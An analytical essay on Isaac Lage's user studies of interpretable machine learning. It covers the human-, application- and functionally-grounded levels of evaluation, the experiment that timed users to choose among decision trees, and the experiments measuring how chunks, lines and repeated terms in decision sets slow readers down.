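# Isaac Lage's case for testing explainable machine learning on people

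## Three ways to evaluate an explanation

A machine learning system learns to make predictions from data, and the most accurate systems are often too complicated for anyone to follow. Researchers in interpretable machine learning try to make them understandable, either by building models simple enough to read or by adding explanations to complicated ones. Isaac Lage is a computer scientist who studies whether people can use these models and explanations. Lage began doctoral work at Harvard under Finale Doshi-Velez in 2017, according to Lage's *Curriculum vitae*, and much of that work was on user studies of interpretability. Lage joined Colby College in Maine in 2023, as Meader (2023) reported in *Fourteen Teachers-Scholars Join Colby's Faculty*. Colby College's *Isaac Lage* (2026) lists Lage as an assistant professor of computer science with a sabbatical fellowship for 2026–27.

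Lage's experiments build on a classification that Doshi-Velez developed with Been Kim, a researcher at Google Brain. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present a model to a person in understandable terms. Because this definition depends on a person's understanding, nobody can tell whether a model meets it by inspecting the model alone.

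### When a problem calls for an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim don't think every system needs to be interpretable. Ad servers, postal code sorters and aircraft collision avoidance systems all run without explaining anything, either because their mistakes do little harm or because engineers have studied the problem and tested the system long enough to trust it. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that explanations are needed when the problem formulation is incomplete, meaning that people want something from the system that they can't fully write down as an objective or a test. They distinguish this from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the error in an uncertain estimate of a missile's position and account for it, whereas incompleteness leaves a bias that nobody has quantified. For example, a lender may want a fair classifier but be unable to define fairness in code, and a clinical system may optimize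 cholesterol control while ignoring whether patients will stick to the treatment.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a mid-1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 ranks patients perfectly by risk. But a rule-based model in the same project had learned that a history of asthma *lowers* the risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment brought their death rate below average. A model that used this pattern to decide who could go home would have sent home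 some of the patients in most danger.

The project team could have repaired the asthma error in the neural networks, but they chose logistic regression instead because they couldn't know what similar errors the networks contained. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a conference tutorial based on their paper, cite the case as a problem that more data or a cleverer algorithm won't solve.

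This is good evidence that doctors have a reason to want a readable model, but weaker evidence that people can catch errors in whatever researchers call readable, since the asthma rule was one line long and any doctor would object to it. In an exercise from the same tutorial, Kim and Doshi-Velez gave the audience some decision trees, which are models that reach a prediction through a branching series of questions about the input. The audience had to follow the branches for a given input and then clap, stomp or raise a hand according to where they ended up. Researchers routinely count both small and large trees as interpretable, but the first full example had three questions and the last had more than twenty. On the slide after the last example, Kim and Doshi-Velez asked whether anyone could explain the tree's overall logic.

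How much a person needs to understand depends on what they are trying to do. Lage and other members of the lab contributed suggestions to *Response to Request for Information* (Doshi-Velez, 2021), a comment to US financial regulators. The comment defines an explanation as information about the system that lets users make the decision they are trying to make. By that standard, a tree might be enough of an explanation to settle one patient's case but far too little to judge whether the model is safe in general.

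### One decision tree, three tests

Doshi-Velez and Kim saw researchers supporting claims of interpretability in two ways. Some showed that a system was useful in an application, or in a simplified version of one. Others declared a class of models interpretable and then presented algorithms for finding good models within it. They wrote that both approaches rely largely on "you'll know it when you see it". They grant that this is a reasonable first check, since humans are making the judgment. But it doesn't show whether two models from the same class are equally easy to understand, or whether a model that suits one application will suit another. Their classification sorts evaluations by who takes part and what task they perform.

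Suppose a team has trained a decision tree to help doctors diagnose pneumonia. The most direct test is to give the tree to doctors and see whether they diagnose better with it. This is application-grounded evaluation, which tests real users on the real task. The team measures the outcomes the tree is meant to improve, such as errors caught or correct diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how well doctors do with explanations written by another human. Such tests take a lot of expert time, so they suggest that researchers shorten the task or use only part of it to get more doctors to agree to take part. The test doesn't show why diagnoses improved. It might be because the tree was short, because it used terms the doctors already knew, or because its first question alone was enough to help. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) make a related complaint about earlier user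 studies in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. These studies often established which of two explanations did better, but rarely which property made the difference, so their results are hard to generalize.

The team could instead use human-grounded evaluation, which recruits people with no medical training and reduces the task to what the researchers take to be its essence. In forward simulation, a participant sees the tree and one patient's details and predicts the tree's output. In the counterfactual version, the participant also sees the output and says which changes to the patient's details would produce a different one. A participant may also just compare two explanations and pick the better one. Lay participants are cheaper and far easier to find than doctors, and the researchers can control factors such as time pressure and the overall difficulty of the task.

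The right answer in forward simulation is whatever the model would output, even when the model is wrong. A participant who follows the branches for an asthmatic patient and answers "low risk" is therefore correct. Doshi-Velez and Kim intend this because they want to measure the quality of the explanation separately from the accuracy of the prediction. But a participant can follow a bad rule without noticing that it is bad, and noticing was the skill that mattered in the pneumonia project. Lay participants also lack the medical knowledge needed to see that the asthma rule is odd.

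Functionally-grounded evaluation is the cheapest option because it needs no participants or ethics approval. The team scores the tree with a proxy, a quantity computed from the model that stands in for measured human understanding. The proxy might be the number of nodes in the tree (its questions and endpoints) or the number of questions a patient has to pass through. A computer can calculate either in a moment. The score is useful only to the extent that the count predicts what a person can do with the tree.

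### What a count leaves open

Proxies are attractive partly because a computer can optimize them. A common way to do so is with a regularizer, a term added to the training objective that penalizes a chosen kind of complexity. The training procedure then looks for the model $M$ that minimizes

$$\text{error}(M) + \lambda \cdot \text{complexity}(M)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of complexity. If complexity is the number of questions in a tree and $\lambda$ is 0.001, an extra question has to cut the error rate by at least a tenth of a percentage point to earn its place.

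Lage and colleagues point out that no one would find a 5,000-node tree as interpretable as a 5-node tree, but that it isn't clear whether designers should worry more about the number of nodes or the length of the paths through them. The two measures can rank even small trees differently. For example, one tree might contain seven questions but put only three to each patient, because the later ones depend on the earlier answers. Another might be a chain of five questions, in which one answer at each step ends the process and the other leads to the next question. A regularizer on the total number of questions favours the chain, with five against seven, while a regularizer on the longest path favours the first tree, with three against five. Which tree a doctor would read faster, or with fewer mistakes, is an empirical question.

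Comparisons between different kinds of model are harder still. The most common proxy is sparsity, the use of few features or few non-zero weights. The pneumonia data in Caruana and colleagues' paper has 46 features per patient, and a model that gave weight to only five of them would be sparse. Other models use prototypes, which are representative cases. A model that classified new patients by their resemblance to one of five stored patients would also be sparse, in a sense. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model sparse in features with a model sparse in prototypes. Both models here have a score of five, but that doesn't show which is easier to understand. A prototype can carry much more information than a feature, since a stored patient might include all 46 measurements, but it may also be easier to take in if doctors are used to thinking in terms of past patients.

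A proxy can even favor the explanations that users like less. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018) cites a case in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim had suggested a possible reason, which is that experts may like a somewhat larger model if it confirms facts they already know. The preference doesn't show that the doctors used the longer trees better, but a regularizer that shrank those trees would have moved them away from what the doctors wanted.

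### When a test without people is enough

Doshi-Velez and Kim still accept functionally-grounded evaluation in some circumstances, mainly when someone has already validated the model class or the regularizer on people. If experiments have shown that doctors can work with trees of a certain size, a later researcher can present a more accurate tree of that size without repeating the experiments. They also allow it when a method is not yet mature or when experiments on people would be unethical. In general, they ask that the evaluation match the claim. A researcher who claims to help doctors should test the tree with doctors, or at least with people on a closely related task. Reporting the size of the trees is enough if the researcher claims only to have a better algorithm for finding small ones.

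The allowance for immature methods seems to me the loose part.

Doshi-Velez and Kim don't say when a method stops being immature, so researchers can keep reporting proxies indefinitely. Many seem to have done so. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms in the title or abstract suggesting that people had taken part in an evaluation. The team read those and found some form of human study in 128, or 0.7% of the total.

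That figure is probably much too low. The search paired words like "user" with words like "evaluation" or "experiment", but not "study", so it would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would bring the share to just 7%. But they also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had tested with users, nearly thirty times their own figure. The two samples differ, and the true share could lie anywhere between the two figures. Even if it is one in five, most papers offer no human evidence of their own, so the soundness of their proxies depends on validation done by others.

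### Linking the three levels

Doshi-Velez and Kim's most ambitious proposal is a way to find out which properties of explanations matter. They imagine a large matrix with a row for each real task and a column for each method. Each cell records how well people performed that task with that method. One cell might hold the result for doctors using a decision tree of depth less than 4 to identify pneumonia patients under 30 in the United States.

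With enough cells filled in, a researcher could apply matrix factorization, a technique also used to recommend films. It gives each task $i$ a short list of numbers $u_i$ and each method $j$ a list $v_j$ of the same length, chosen so that the product $u_i \cdot v_j$ is close to the recorded performance. The product also predicts performance in untested cells. Tasks with similar numbers probably need similar explanations, even if one comes from a hospital and the other from a social media company. The researcher would still have to work out what the numbers mean by guessing what similar tasks have in common and checking the guess.

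Doshi-Velez and Kim concede that filling in the table would take a lot of work, because every cell is an application-grounded experiment. So they guess at the hidden factors, and researchers can test those guesses with less effort on simplified tasks. Tasks may differ in how long the user has, how expert the user is, what part of the problem is incomplete, and whether the user wants to understand one decision or the whole model. Methods may differ in what the basic units of an explanation are, how many there are, and how they combine.

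Tests that use proxies or simplified tasks help only if their results carry over to real applications. Doshi-Velez and Kim leave three questions about this open: which proxies are best for which real applications, what a simplified task must preserve to keep the essence of the real one, and what researchers should consider when they use experiments on people to characterize proxies.

Lage's experiments with Doshi-Velez, Kim and others mostly address the last of these. The 2018 paper used the time people took to simulate a model as a basis for choosing between models, and the 2019 experiments varied the complexity of if-then rules to see what slowed people down. Both tested people on simplified tasks to learn which proxies, if any, track what people can do with a model. Researchers had been computing these proxies without testing people.

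## Choosing a model by timing its users

A regularizer needs a formula for complexity, and researchers usually pick one without evidence that it matches what people find hard. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage and colleagues tried to avoid the formula by timing people as they used a model and searching for an accurate model that people could use quickly. Lage wrote the paper with Andrew Ross, Kim, Doshi-Velez and Samuel Gershman, a Harvard psychologist, and presented it in 2018 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

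### What the search maximizes

The aim is to find the model $M$ that maximizes a product of two factors, given the data $X$:

$$p(X \mid M)\, p(M)$$

The first factor, the likelihood, measures how well the model accounts for the data. The second, the prior, normally expresses what a researcher believes about models before seeing any data, but here it represents how interpretable the model is. This is closely related to training with a regularizer, because the negative logarithm of the product is $-\log p(X \mid M) - \log p(M)$, an error term plus a penalty. Picking a complexity penalty is therefore in effect picking a prior. Lage and colleagues estimate $p(M)$ from people's behavior instead of defining it with a formula based on nodes or features.

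Lage's team treats accuracy roughly as a pass mark, because experts often want the model they can understand best among those that perform well enough. The team discards models below an accuracy threshold and gives the rest the same likelihood, so only the prior $p(M)$ distinguishes them.

To estimate $p(M)$, the team times people on forward simulation. If $\bar{T}(x, M)$ is their mean response time for model $M$ and input $x$, and $T_{\max}$ is a cap, the human-interpretability score is

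$$\text{HIS}(x, M) = \begin{cases} T_{\max} - \bar{T}(x, M) & \text{if } \bar{T}(x, M) \le T_{\max} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The prior is proportional to the average of this score over the inputs the model is likely to receive. In practice, the team averages over a small sample of them.

Suppose the two small trees compared earlier, the chain of five questions and the branching tree of seven, are equally accurate at telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. With a cap of 60 seconds and four sampled mushrooms, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

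| | Mushroom 1 | Mushroom 2 | Mushroom 3 | Mushroom 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, mean time (s) | 8 | 8 | 12 | 32 | 15 |
| Chain, score | 52 | 52 | 48 | 28 | 45 |
| Branching tree, mean time (s) | 18 | 20 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Branching tree, score | 42 | 40 | 41 | 41 | 41 |

The chain wins, even though its longest path is longer. But if mushroom 2 had also gone all the way down the chain and taken 32 seconds, the chain's average would have dropped to 39 and the branching tree would have won. So the ranking of the two trees can depend on the mix of inputs, which counting nodes would not reveal.

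The score ignores whether participants were right, so a person who guesses in five seconds gives the tree a better score than one who reads it properly in fifteen. That probably did little harm in the paper's main experiments, where accuracy stayed above 85%, but it would matter with careless participants. Lage and colleagues chose forward simulation because they had no particular application in mind, and they note that researchers who do could use another task, such as catching the model's errors.

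### Testing a few models out of hundreds

Each evaluation of $p(M)$ requires a user study, so the team first did as much as possible by computer. They trained 500 decision trees for each of three datasets, randomly varying the training settings so that the trees would differ. They set the accuracy thresholds a little below the best accuracy they could reach. On the census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, the best trees were 83% accurate and the threshold was 80%. On the mushroom data, the best trees made no errors and the threshold was 95%.

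The team then times people on one tree and uses a Gaussian process to estimate the rest. This statistical method predicts a value for each untested tree from the tested trees most similar to it, and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. Two trees count as similar if they rely on the same features to about the same degree.

The team chooses the next tree by subtracting the uncertainty from each tree's predicted time and taking the lowest result. For example, a tree predicted to take 20 seconds, give or take 2, gets 18. One predicted to take 23 seconds, give or take 8, gets 15, so people take a quiz on that one next. Its predicted time is longer, but it has a better chance of turning out very fast. The new times go into the Gaussian process and the cycle repeats. The measure of similarity is fairly crude, since a small tree and a large one can rely on the same features, and the paper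 lists better measures as future work.

Nobody can follow a neural network step by step, so the method builds a small decision tree that approximates the network around one input. The team samples 10,000 variations on the input, records the network's output for each, and fits deeper and deeper trees until one matches the network's output on at least 90% of a held-out portion. If nearly all the variations get the same output, there is no nearby decision boundary to explain, and the team gives the network the full score for that input. A network can therefore score well partly because few inputs lie near its boundary. If 30% of inputs do, and their average score is 35 out of 60, the network's overall score is $0.3 \times 35 + 0.7 \times 60 = 52.5$.

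A fast time on such a tree shows that the imitation is easy to read, but the imitation can differ from the network on up to a tenth of nearby cases. Lage and colleagues tried the neural-network version only in simulation, on forest-cover data. The people they timed all read ordinary decision trees.

### When a proxy plays the part of the human

Before running the search with people, the team simulated it with each of four proxies in their place: the average length of the path an input takes through the tree, the average number of different features on that path, the total number of nodes, and the number of features the tree uses in total (the "non-zero" features).

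The first simulation assumed that people's response times followed one proxy exactly, while the designer used another to guess which models were interpretable. The team found the best model by the first proxy and looked up its rank under the second. A rank of 0 means that the same model was best under both. At a rank of 50, a designer working down the list would go through fifty models before reaching the one people found easiest. For some pairs of proxies the rank was large, and Lage and colleagues concluded that optimizing an arbitrary proxy is a poor way to get an interpretable model. The proxies also disagreed in a very different pattern on a synthetic dataset than on the real ones, which suggests that researchers can't use artificial data to determine how proxies will disagree on real data.

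This is solid evidence that the four proxies aren't interchangeable, even among trees that all pass the same accuracy test. But no people were involved, so it isn't evidence that any of the proxies is a poor guide to human response times. If response times did follow the number of nodes, for example, minimizing nodes would work fine.

The second simulation tested whether a rough measurement of the right quantity is more useful than an exact measurement of the wrong one. The team again used one proxy in place of the human, but computed it on only a small number of inputs, as they would have to with real participants. This often selected a better model than computing a different proxy precisely, because the error from a small sample shrinks as inputs are added, while the error from measuring the wrong thing remains. The result held across the datasets, although the neural networks needed more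 inputs than the trees did.

The simulation used a proxy that gives the same value every time it is computed on the same inputs, so the only noise came from the choice of inputs. In a user study, measurements would also vary from person to person, and from one minute to the next for the same person. The simulation therefore makes a few measurements look more informative than they would be with real participants.

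Finally, the team ran the full search 100 times with each proxy in place of the human, testing ten models per run. With every proxy, the search found better models than choosing ten at random did.

### Timing people

Lage and colleagues had hoped to recruit participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In a pilot they compared a tree with medium-length paths and a tree with long ones, and kept 33 responses for the first and 24 for the second. The mean times were 31.6 and 30.9 seconds and the medians were 26.9 and 30.3, so the means slightly favored the tree with long paths while the medians favored the other. With standard errors of two to four seconds, the team couldn't tell which tree was faster to use. Different people had seen each tree, so differences between the people could also have affected the times. A complete search with samples of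 this size would have cost about $1,000, and larger samples would have cost more, so the team abandoned the plan.

Lage and colleagues recruited machine learning graduate students and postdocs who were willing to take a quiz on every decision tree in a search. Seven took part for the census data and nine for the mushroom data. Each search lasted ten iterations, and in each iteration participants answered eight questions about one tree. Two more quizzes covered trees chosen for comparison because they scored best on some proxy measure.

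Response times fell as the search went on, and ended up close to those for the comparison trees. Some of the proxy scores also fell, although the algorithm had no access to them. The search converged on a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths for the mushroom data, and one with the fewest features for the census data. Lage and colleagues take this as a sign that the kind of simplicity that matters to people varies by dataset.

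This evidence is only suggestive, because the differences weren't statistically significant and each dataset had one human run, against 100 simulated runs per proxy. The census search might have ended on a different tree if it had started from another one. Practice could also explain some of the speedup, since people saw the later trees after taking the most quizzes. To check, the team had one person take the same quiz ten times. That person got about two seconds faster, which was small compared with the differences between trees, but one person repeating one quiz is a weak control for two groups who saw a new tree in each round.

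The search also did no better than the proxies, matching the times of trees that a computer could have found by minimizing the right count. It doesn't require knowing in advance which count is right, but that is worth the effort only if the right count changes from one dataset to the next. The simulations can't establish that it does, and the human runs are too small to.

The paper concludes that proxies may be "a good starting point" but are not the full story. It also recommends running such studies with the people who will use the model, who are likely to be more patient than crowd workers and to know the task better. The students and postdocs were patient and could presumably read a decision tree, but they weren't using the model to decide which mushrooms to eat.

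### Other stand-ins for users

Lage had relied on a proxy a year earlier. In *The Neural LASSO* (2017), Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez trained neural networks with a penalty on how strongly the output responds to small changes in each feature, so that each prediction would depend on few features. On the census income task, the average number of features that mattered to a prediction fell from 35 to 9 with no loss of accuracy. On a task of sorting newsgroup posts, it fell from 4,167 to 35, but performance dropped from 0.90 to 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The three researchers relied on earlier work for the assumption that models with fewer features are more interpretable, and did not test it on people. The 2018 runs with people give that assumption some weak support on the census data, and less on the mushroom data.

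A designer can also use a computational model of how a person reasons. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) studied summaries that show what an AI agent does in a few situations so that people can predict what it would do in others. A person might copy the action from the most similar example, or might infer the agent's goal and reason from that. An algorithm that selects examples for the summary picks different ones depending on which kind of reasoning it is designed for.

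The team tested both kinds of summary on 147 people. In a simulated HIV treatment task, 78% described copying from similar examples. Participants given summaries that assumed this predicted 45% of the agent's actions, compared with 33% for those given the other kind and 25% for guessing. In a task about moving around a grid, 27% described inferring a goal, 15% described copying, and the rest were too vague to classify. Participants did about equally well with the two kinds of summary there, at 38% and 37%. In computer simulations of the grid task, a reader who inferred goals had got every test question right with the matching summary and 22% with the other. Even the participants who reported inferring goals did no better with one summary than with the other, so the simulation was a poor predictor of their results.

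In *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (2020), Lage and Doshi-Velez returned to having people shape a model during training. Medical records contain hundreds of codes for drugs and diagnoses, while clinicians think in broader concepts such as anxiety. Their algorithm proposes codes that might belong to a concept, and the user accepts or rejects each one. On psychiatric records, the resulting concepts matched the intended ones 78% of the time, compared with 65% for the best alternative. Predictions based on them were 61% accurate, compared with 67% for a method that people could not interpret.

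But the user in these experiments was a program that accepted any code on a list the researchers had drawn up. Lage and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that they hadn't tested the method extensively with users, and that real people might accept a code that makes the concept worse. An earlier workshop version, *Human in the Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations*, included an interview with one clinical expert.

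Better evidence against a proxy comes from a study of contrastive explanations, which describe only how something differs from what a person already knows. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022), participants memorized a simple rule for moving through a maze, attributed to a player called Alice, then used a decision tree to predict another agent's moves. A complete tree gave the agent's move in every case, while a contrastive tree gave it only where it differed from Alice's and otherwise referred participants to her rule.

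Large trees had nine or ten endpoints and small ones had four or five. People were faster with the complete tree when both trees were large or when the complete tree was smaller. When the *contrastive* tree was smaller, with about half as many endpoints, they were no faster with it and didn't find it significantly easier, even though it was clearly simpler by node count. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the effort of applying Alice's rule, which a node count leaves out, may be the cause. Forgetting the rule is an unlikely cause, since 98% recalled it correctly halfway through. The team excluded 36 of the 87 participants for failing practice questions, so the result applies to people who are fairly comfortable reading trees.

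Since moving to Colby College, Lage has worked more on what users know that a model doesn't. The college lists AI-assisted decisions under partial information among Lage's interests. In *Towards Integrating Personal Knowledge into Test-Time Predictions*, Lage, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024) argue that explanations help only people who know how the prediction ought to be made. They imagine a transgender man whose hospital record lists him as female. A model flags him for heart risk because his hemoglobin is high for a woman. Testosterone treatment can raise hemoglobin, but he doesn't know that, so an explanation of the prediction wouldn't help him notice the mistake. They propose that the system ask each user a few well-chosen questions, such as whether he takes testosterone, and update its prediction.

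Li, Lefebvre and colleagues tested some of the assumptions behind this proposal in *User Studies in Human-Feature-Integration* (2025), a paper from Lage's group at Colby. In one study, 58 people chose which facts about their health they would want a model to use. Most were confident in their choices but said they would still prefer a set chosen by computer. The group has yet to test which set leads to better predictions. For another study, they recruited 107 people on Mechanical Turk but kept the data from only 41. Of those excluded, 49 had reported using generative AI during the survey.

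## Which kinds of complexity slow people down

The designer of a regularizer needs to know which property of a tree makes it quick to read. The 2018 search could find a tree that people read quickly, but it didn't show which property was responsible. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the properties of a model separately and measured how much longer people took to use it.

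Lage shares first authorship with Emily Chen, Jeffrey He and Menaka Narayanan, and the other authors are Kim, Gershman and Doshi-Velez. The project began without Lage among the authors. In February 2018, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues released *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, which tested 600 recruits on one task. The 2019 experiments used three tasks and 900 recruits. A longer technical report describes the pilot studies and how the questions were constructed.

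### Three questions about an alien

The experiments use decision sets, which are models made of independent if-then rules, so a reader can go straight to the rule that fits. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) had compared them with decision lists, in which a rule applies only if none of the rules above it does. People answered multiple-choice questions about the decision sets 22% faster and 17% more accurately.

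Participants in the 2019 experiments saw rules about what an alien wants in various situations. Here is a small set of the same kind, made up for illustration:

| If | the alien wants |
|---|---|
| windy and weekend and laughing | dairy and vegetables |
| windy and weekend and calm | grains or fruit |
| snowing or sleepy | fruit and spices |

A dictionary next to the rules lists milk as dairy, carrots as a vegetable, rice as a grain, mango as a fruit and ginger as a spice.

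In forward simulation, a person works out what the system should recommend. If it is a windy weekend and the alien is laughing, the answer is dairy and vegetables, because the first rule fits.

The verification task is to decide whether a meal of milk and carrots would satisfy this alien. It would, because the meal contains one food from each of the required groups.

Finally, suppose the alien is calm instead of laughing. The counterfactual task is to decide if this changes whether milk and carrots will satisfy it. Here it does, because the second rule now applies and the meal contains neither grains nor fruit. To answer, you have to work through the rules for both situations.

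The phrase "windy and weekend" appears in two of the rules. This is what Lage and colleagues call a cognitive chunk, a combination of input conditions that can recur in the rules as one concept. The chunk is implicit in the table because the rules spell it out each time. A designer could make it explicit by adding a line that defines "windy and weekend" as "outing" and then writing the first rule as "outing and laughing".

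### Why aliens, and why rules written by hand

Lage and colleagues regard real tasks as the ultimate goal, but people bring their own knowledge to them. Someone who knows which drug treats a sore throat can answer a question about a medical model without reading the model. The team therefore asked about what aliens eat, a subject on which nobody has prior beliefs. They also told participants that each question concerned a different alien, so they wouldn't carry conclusions from one question to the next.

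Half of the experiments were about food and half were about medicine. In the medical experiments, the inputs were symptoms and the outputs were classes of drugs. The team invented drug names that begin with the same letter as their class, such as Aerove and Adenon for antibiotics, to make them about as easy to handle as the names of foods. The medical experiments were meant to have higher stakes, since a bad prescription can kill. But the patient was an alien, so it is hard to know how much participants felt that difference.

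The researchers wrote the rules by hand to imitate those that a learning algorithm produces. This let them, for example, add lines while keeping the number of repeated terms fixed, whereas two trained models would usually differ in several ways at once. But because the rules didn't come from a trained model, the experiments can't show how much accuracy a designer would lose by making a real model simpler.

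### The design

The team varied three kinds of complexity, each in a separate experiment:

- **Model size:** 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each output. "Dairy and vegetables" has two output terms.
- **Cognitive chunks:** 1, 3 or 5 chunks, either named or unnamed.
- **Repeated terms:** the conditions that described the alien's situation appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in the rules.

The team had reasons from psychology to expect each of these to matter. George Miller argued in a 1956 paper that people can hold about seven items in working memory, but that an item can be a meaningful group. For example, the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. The team therefore expected named chunks to help. They expected repeated terms to hurt, because a person looking for the right rule has to check every line containing a relevant term.

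With two domains, this made six experiments. The team recruited 150 different people on Mechanical Turk for each, or 900 in total. In the size and chunk experiments, each participant answered 18 questions, one for each combination of levels and task, and so saw every level of one kind of complexity, unlike participants in the pilot for the 2018 search. The team subtracted each person's average time from their responses so that slow readers didn't distort the comparison.

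Participants took a tutorial and then answered three practice questions, followed by another three if they got any wrong. Lage and colleagues analyzed only people who got every question in one of the sets right. They also excluded six who spent more than five minutes on a single question, presumably because they were distracted. That left 367 people, about 41% of those recruited, whom Lage and colleagues describe as already having a basic competence with logical rules. The slowdowns below therefore apply to them, and people who failed the practice questions might have found the same rules much harder.

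### What each kind of complexity cost

The team fitted a linear regression to the response times in each experiment, using only correct answers. The coefficients estimate how many seconds each extra unit of complexity added. Multiplying them by the range tested gives the difference between the simplest and the most complex version:

| Added complexity | Clinical, per unit | Recipe, per unit | Range tested | Clinical, full range | Recipe, full range |
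|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive chunk | 6.0 s | 5.9 s | 1 to 5 | 24 s | 24 s |
| Line | 1.2 s | 1.0 s | 2 to 10 | 9 s | 8 s |
| Output term | 2.4 s | 1.6 s | 2 to 5 | 7 s | 5 s |
| Repetition (not significant) | 1.9 s | 0.9 s | 2 to 5 | 6 s | 3 s |

Going from one chunk to five slowed people down more than increasing both the lines from two to ten and the output terms from two to five. Lage and colleagues conclude that chunks matter most, then model size, and that repeated terms have relatively little effect.

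They also write that lines and output terms had a statistically significant effect only in the recipe domain, but in their table the effect is significant only in the clinical domain. They corrected for the number of tests they ran, which was 66 by a count of the table, so a significant result needed a p-value below about 0.0008. The clinical p-values for both factors are below 0.0001, while the recipe ones are 0.003 and 0.038. The mistake is probably in the text, because the recipe column matches the numbers in a 2018 workshop paper where Lage and colleagues reported only the recipe experiments. They also seem to swap the domains in at least two other places in the text. None of this affects the overall ranking, but the table is the more reliable source for domain-specific results.

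Chunks' first place in the ranking looks fairly secure, with two caveats. The first is that participants could skip many of the lines but none of the chunks. The team designed the chunk questions so that answering them required working through every chunk. In the size experiment, each input condition appeared three times however many lines there were, so participants didn't need many of the lines in a ten-line set. Part of the six seconds is therefore time spent on an extra step of reasoning, and lines added little time partly because people didn't have to use most of them.

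The other caveat is that adding unnamed chunks to a fixed number of lines presumably made the conditions longer. The size experiment varied the number of lines and the length of the outputs, but not the length of the conditions. So the result may partly be due to long conditions being hard to work through, whether or not people think of them as concepts.

The difference between the effects of model size and repeated terms is much less certain. The clinical estimate for repeated terms was not significant, but working back from its p-value of 0.247 gives a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 5 seconds per repetition. At the top of that range, the three added repetitions would add 15 seconds, more than eight extra lines do. In the February 2018 experiments, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues found a significant effect of repeated terms in the recipe domain, at 2.4 seconds per repetition. An extra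 line added 3.8 seconds in one domain and 3.3 in the other, about three times the later figures. Those experiments used only the verification task, which might explain the difference, but in that case the time an extra line adds depends on the task more than the 2019 papers suggest.

No statistical test compared the three kinds of complexity. Lage and colleagues ran the six experiments one after another between July and December 2018, and defend this by saying they don't directly compare experiments. But ranking chunks above lines and lines above repetitions does compare them, and each experiment had different participants.

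### Names made chunks slower

Naming a chunk slowed people down, which was the biggest surprise. Participants were 13 seconds faster with unnamed chunks in the clinical domain and 8 seconds faster in the recipe domain. The team had predicted the opposite because a name shortens the rules by replacing several conditions with one.

Lage and colleagues suggest that people may prefer to work out the answer from one long line instead of two short ones, or that the extra definitions made the rules harder to scan. In the example above, a reader of the unnamed version can find "windy", "weekend" and "laughing" together in the first rule. A reader of the named version has to find "windy and weekend" in the definition, remember that it means "outing", and then look for "outing" in the rules.

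The experiment gave names little chance to help. Each name appeared only twice in the rules after its definition, and participants couldn't get used to it because the next question used different terms. A doctor, by contrast, already knows what "diabetic" means. Lage and colleagues call for follow-up studies with more familiar concepts and concepts that recur more often. They also cite an earlier study by Schmid and colleagues in which recognizable intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster. So the result is a reason not to assume that an algorithm helps people by inventing and labeling new concepts, but it provides little evidence about concepts that users already know.

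### Accuracy and ratings

None of the kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people dealt with harder rules by taking longer. In pilot studies with a time limit, accuracy was much lower, because people guessed instead of letting the time run out. A doctor with two minutes per patient might therefore make more mistakes with a complex model than with a simple one.

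After each answer, participants rated how hard the model was to use on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). These ratings mostly followed the response times. Each added chunk raised the rating by about 0.2 points, each output term by 0.12 and each line by 0.05. Repetition again had no significant effect after the correction. People rated unnamed chunks as easier than named ones, though according to the table the difference was significant only in the clinical domain.

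The type of task mattered more than most kinds of complexity. Counterfactual questions took between 9 and 21 seconds longer than forward simulation, depending on the experiment, and people rated them up to one point harder. They were also the only task with clearly lower accuracy. Verification usually took longer than forward simulation but less time than counterfactual questions.

Lage and colleagues emphasize that the effects of complexity were consistent across domains and tasks. The consistency across domains is real but limited, because the team wrote one decision set for each combination of levels and changed only the words between domains. If a ten-line set happened to be unusually easy, it would have been so in both domains. The evidence for consistency across tasks comes from comparing graphs, because the regressions gave each task its own baseline but assumed that an extra line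 or chunk added the same number of seconds in all three.

### What to penalize

The experiments were meant to help researchers choose better regularizers. Making a model simpler often makes it less accurate, so a designer should penalize the kinds of complexity that slow users down the most and tolerate the others. Simplifying an explanation of a more complicated model can likewise make it less faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model computes less accurately. If repeating a term barely slows readers down, the explanation can repeat terms wherever that makes it more faithful.

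As an illustration, the clinical coefficients would give a penalty of

$$6.0 \times \text{chunks} + 1.2 \times \text{lines} + 2.4 \times \text{output terms}$$

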